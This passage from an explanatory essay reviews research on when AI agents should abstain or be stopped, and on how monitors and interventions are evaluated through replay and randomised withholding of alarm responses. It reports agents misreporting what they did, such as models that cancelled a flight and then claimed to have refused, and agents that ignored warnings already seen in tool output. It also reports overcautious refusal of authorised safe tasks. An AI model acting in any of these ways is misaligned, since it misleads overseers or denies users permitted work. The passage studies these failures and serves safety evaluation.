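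Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) also tested this in *Designing for Doubt*. Of their 144 simulated scenarios, 24 were safe tasks that the user had explicitly authorised. Instructions to pause when something was missing cut the number of these tasks GPT-4o completed from 19 (79.2%) to one (4.2%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more with the instructions than without.

A check outside the model worked more consistently. Before each tool call, it tested whether required information was missing, whether the current state could be confirmed, and whether the user had approved the action. Across seven models, agents with this check stopped in 87.5–91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75–92% of the safe ones. The hazards matched the three things the check looked for, so it would probably do worse on problems its designers hadn't anticipated.

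An agent can also receive a warning and carry on. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and stop in the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. When agents failed to stop on those tasks, they had already seen the reason in a tool's output 74% of the time.

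Liu and colleagues also describe *post-hoc abstention*, in which an agent takes the action and then claims to have refused. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### When a failed task is the better result

If a person stops the customer-records agent at step 7, it fails its task, but the company still has its customer records. A test that measures only task success would score this run lower than one that deleted the live table but finished the job.

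The intervention formula has the same problem if $p$, $r$ and $d$ refer only to completed tasks. Stopping an agent for good never completes a task, so $r$ is zero, the threshold is 100%, and stopping can never help by that measure.

Counting the harm changes the answer. Suppose that preventing the harm is worth as much as $L$ completed tasks. Stopping is then worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{d}{rL + d}.$$

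Here $r$ is the share of harmful runs that the alarm stops in time, and $d$ is the share of healthy runs that it stops needlessly. With a timely recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is 20% if preventing the harm is worth one completed task. If it is worth 20 tasks, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, or one harmful run in 80. If someone can check the action and let a healthy run resume, both $d$ and the threshold are smaller.

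Zhang and colleagues build a similar judgment into their scoring. A success is worth 1, quitting 0 and a failure −1, before small deductions for steps and handovers. Without those deductions, an agent should quit if its chance of success is below 50%. If failure meant losing a database and counted as −20, that threshold would rise to about 95%.

Many evaluations do not make this distinction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite earlier research on web-agent graders that give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) found that only 26 of 102 agent-safety evaluations treated stopping safely as a separate outcome.

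### The run that nobody sees

Once an alarm stops a run, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent would have caused harm, which is the paradox of prognostics again. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times. Alarms stop 100 runs, and nine of the other 900 cause harm. Without the alarms, there could have been anywhere from 9 to 109 harmful runs, so the alarms may have prevented as many as 100 or none at all, and more logs of the same kind wouldn't settle the number.

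Bouke therefore treats a monitor that stops runs differently from one that only observes. Stopping a run is a competing event, meaning that it prevents either harm or success from occurring later in the run. Evaluators would be assuming that the alarm worked if they counted the 100 stopped runs as safe, or that it was never wrong if they counted them all as prevented harms. A monitor that only observes avoids this problem, but evaluators can't use it to learn whether responding to the alarm would have helped.

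One remedy is to rebuild the run, as in the restart experiments, then let one copy of the agent continue from the alarm while stopping or correcting another. Zhang and colleagues did this for every action they compared, keeping a replay only if it matched the original run at every step. Li and colleagues did it at every step before the last, including steps where no alarm would have fired, so they could also measure how much intervening harmed successful runs.

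Replay takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues needed about twice as much to run both continuing and intervening as to run continuing alone, although in one test a quarter of the extra branches preserved 92% of the benefit. A single replay can also be misleading because agents behave partly at random. When Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the actions five times each, the best choice changed in 4.2% of ALFWorld cases and 8.3% of cases in a simulated science lab. Like restarts, replay isn't an option on a company's live systems.

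Another remedy is to withhold the response to some alarms at random inside a sandbox. The system records each alarm, then responds with 50% probability and otherwise lets the agent continue. Chance alone decides which alarms get a response, so any consistent difference between the two groups comes from responding.

For example, suppose 100 alarms are withheld and 100 get a response. Harm follows 40 of the withheld alarms and 12 of the others. Responding then prevents about 28 harmful runs per 100 alarms, with a 95% margin of about 12 either way. The withheld group also shows that about 60 of every 100 alarms were unnecessary. Comparing the number of completed tasks in the two groups would show how much the interruptions affect task completion.

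Choosing at random whether to respond to an alarm requires only one ending per run and no exact replay, but it requires many alarms if harm is rare. To show reliably that responding cuts harm from 1% of alarms to 0.2%, researchers would need about 1,500 alarms in each group. If a run can set off several alarms, they should make the random choice once per run, because responding to the first alarm changes what happens next.

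The experiment also has to stay in the sandbox when the action is irreversible, because withholding a correct alarm from a live agent would let it delete a real database. The result then depends on how closely the sandbox resembles the company's real systems. If the test database has clear labels and the real one doesn't, the experiment could miss the mistake that the alarm is meant to catch.
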